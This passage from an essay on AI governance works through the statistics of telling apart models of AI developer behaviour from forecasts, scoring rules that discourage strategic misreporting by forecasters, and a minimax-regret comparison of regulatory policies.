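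Bunching is good evidence that actors respond to measurement, but it's weaker evidence against behavioural models, since someone who modelled the companies' incentives could predict the cluster and roughly where it would be. A limit the regulator kept secret would be more revealing. *Searching for Smurfs* applies this idea to the alert thresholds banks use to catch money launderers, since transactions that bunch under a threshold would suggest that the launderers know it.

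### How many questions it would take

Suppose one model gives each of several independent events a 30% chance, another gives each a 10% chance, and a forecaster starts at even odds between the two models. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the 30% model by 0.30/0.10, or 3, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the forecaster can work out how much a question contributes on average. If the 30% model is right, each question adds

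0.30 × ln(0.30/0.10) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.90) = 0.330 − 0.176 = 0.154

to the logarithm of the odds in its favour. If the 10% model is right, each question adds

0.10 × ln(0.10/0.30) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.70) = −0.110 + 0.226 = 0.116

in favour of that model instead. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.00. Dividing by 0.154 gives 19.5, and dividing by 0.116 gives 25.8. On average it therefore takes about 20 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 if the 30% model is right, and 26 if the 10% model is.

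These figures are averages, and luck matters a lot. If six of 20 events happen, the odds in favour of the 30% model are about 22 to 1, but if five happen, they are less than 6 to 1. Even if that model is exactly right, there is only a 58% chance that six or more events will happen. The forecaster would need 50 to 60 questions for a 90% chance of reaching 20 to 1.

The questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI developers mostly aren't, because the companies hear about the same incidents, answer to the same governments and react to each other. Suppose a forecaster asks whether each of four developers will pause this year, and in practice they either all pause or all carry on. If they pause, a forecaster who treats the answers as independent will multiply the odds by 3 four times and get 81 to 1. The correct figure is 3 to 1, because once one answer is known, the other three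 add no information.

Real developers are somewhere in between. A standard approximation is that n questions in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ within each group, are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. Twenty questions in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth eight. It would take 50 of them to be worth 20, and at four questions a year that's more than 12 years.

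Forecasters can't do much about the number of developers, but they can choose questions on which the models' predictions differ more. If the probability is 60% under one model and 10% under the other, it takes about four questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the first model if it is right, and about six to reach the same odds for the second if that one is right. Conditional forecasts can also reveal larger differences. Two models may both put the chance of a pause in an ordinary year at about 10%, yet their predictions may differ sharply on what a developer will do after a specific bad test result.

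### Rewarding accuracy when forecasts change events

All these tests assume that forecasters say what they believe, but the earlier example of the coin showed that the Brier score can reward exaggeration when a forecast changes events. If the forecast is f and the true probability is p, the average score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part measures the forecaster's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Exaggeration helped with the coin because it reduced the second part by more than it increased the first.

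Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule solves this in general, even for conditional forecasts. One of their remedies is to score only the first part. In the coin example, the stable forecast of 75% would then score 0, and the exaggerated forecast of 83% would get a slightly worse score of about 0.004. Nobody knows p, so the scorer has to estimate it from repeated cases. If h is the share of n comparable events that happened, the estimate of the error is

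(h − f)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

The second term subtracts the part of the gap expected from chance. But it requires at least two cases for every condition, and many more for a stable estimate, so this correction works better for loans and hospital admissions than for pauses by AI developers, which are rare.

A conditional forecast can also mislead the person who asked for it. Suppose a government will choose whichever of two policies has the better forecast. The first would succeed 50% of the time and the second 25%. An honest forecaster gets an average Brier score of 0.25, because the government chooses the first policy. A dishonest one says the first policy has only a 20% chance. The government then chooses the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the forecaster's score improves to 0.19. The false forecast is never scored because the government doesn't try the first policy.

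*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes hiring two forecasters and paying each for the difference between their scores. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the government towards the more predictable policy, because the rival's score improves by the same amount. If the government also believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each policy, an honest rival's forecast of 50% will keep the government on the first policy, and the liar will score 0.09 less than the rival. Hudson proves that honesty about the best policy is the only stable outcome, assuming that both forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. But a forecaster who works for a developer or wants a particular law might accept a worse score.

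Single forecasts have partial solutions too. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules make a forecaster's best report as close to accurate as one likes. These rules are impractical because they have to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. No such rule exists for questions with three or more possible answers. Oesterheld and colleagues also find that a betting market comes close to an accurate forecast if every trader is too small to move the price enough to change the event. Kalshi's market on pauses is too thin to meet that condition.

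### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Governments will have to make rules for AI long before anyone has 50 good questions, but they can look for a policy that works tolerably well whichever model of the developers is right. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed one method in 1951. A government would calculate each policy's regret under each model, which is how much worse the result would be than that of the best policy under that model. It would then choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

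Suppose a government is choosing between three policies. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means more harm, including the cost of the policy itself.

| Policy | Harm if developers carry on as before | Harm if developers adapt to the rule | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on voluntary pledges | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Limit training compute | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Embed evaluators in the companies | 3 | 4 | 3 |

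The evaluators are the most expensive option if developers behave as before, but they have the smallest maximum regret because they would be harder for developers to evade than a fixed limit.

A government willing to use probabilities can compare the policies by their average harm. If q is the chance that developers will adapt, pledges cause an average harm of 12q and evaluators 3 + q, so evaluators are better when q is above 3/11, or about 27%. The compute limit never has the lowest average harm. A government that began at 50% would therefore need evidence of only about 2.7 to 1 against adaptation before it switched to pledges. On average, that would take seven to nine questions like those in the calculation above, instead of 20 to 26.

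This approach's answer depends on which policies and models are on the list, and developers may respond in a way that none of the models includes. Someone who thinks evaluators would be easy to mislead would put a much higher number than 4 in the table, and could reasonably reach a different conclusion. But that disagreement is about how well one policy works, which a government could begin to test by embedding evaluators in a single company.
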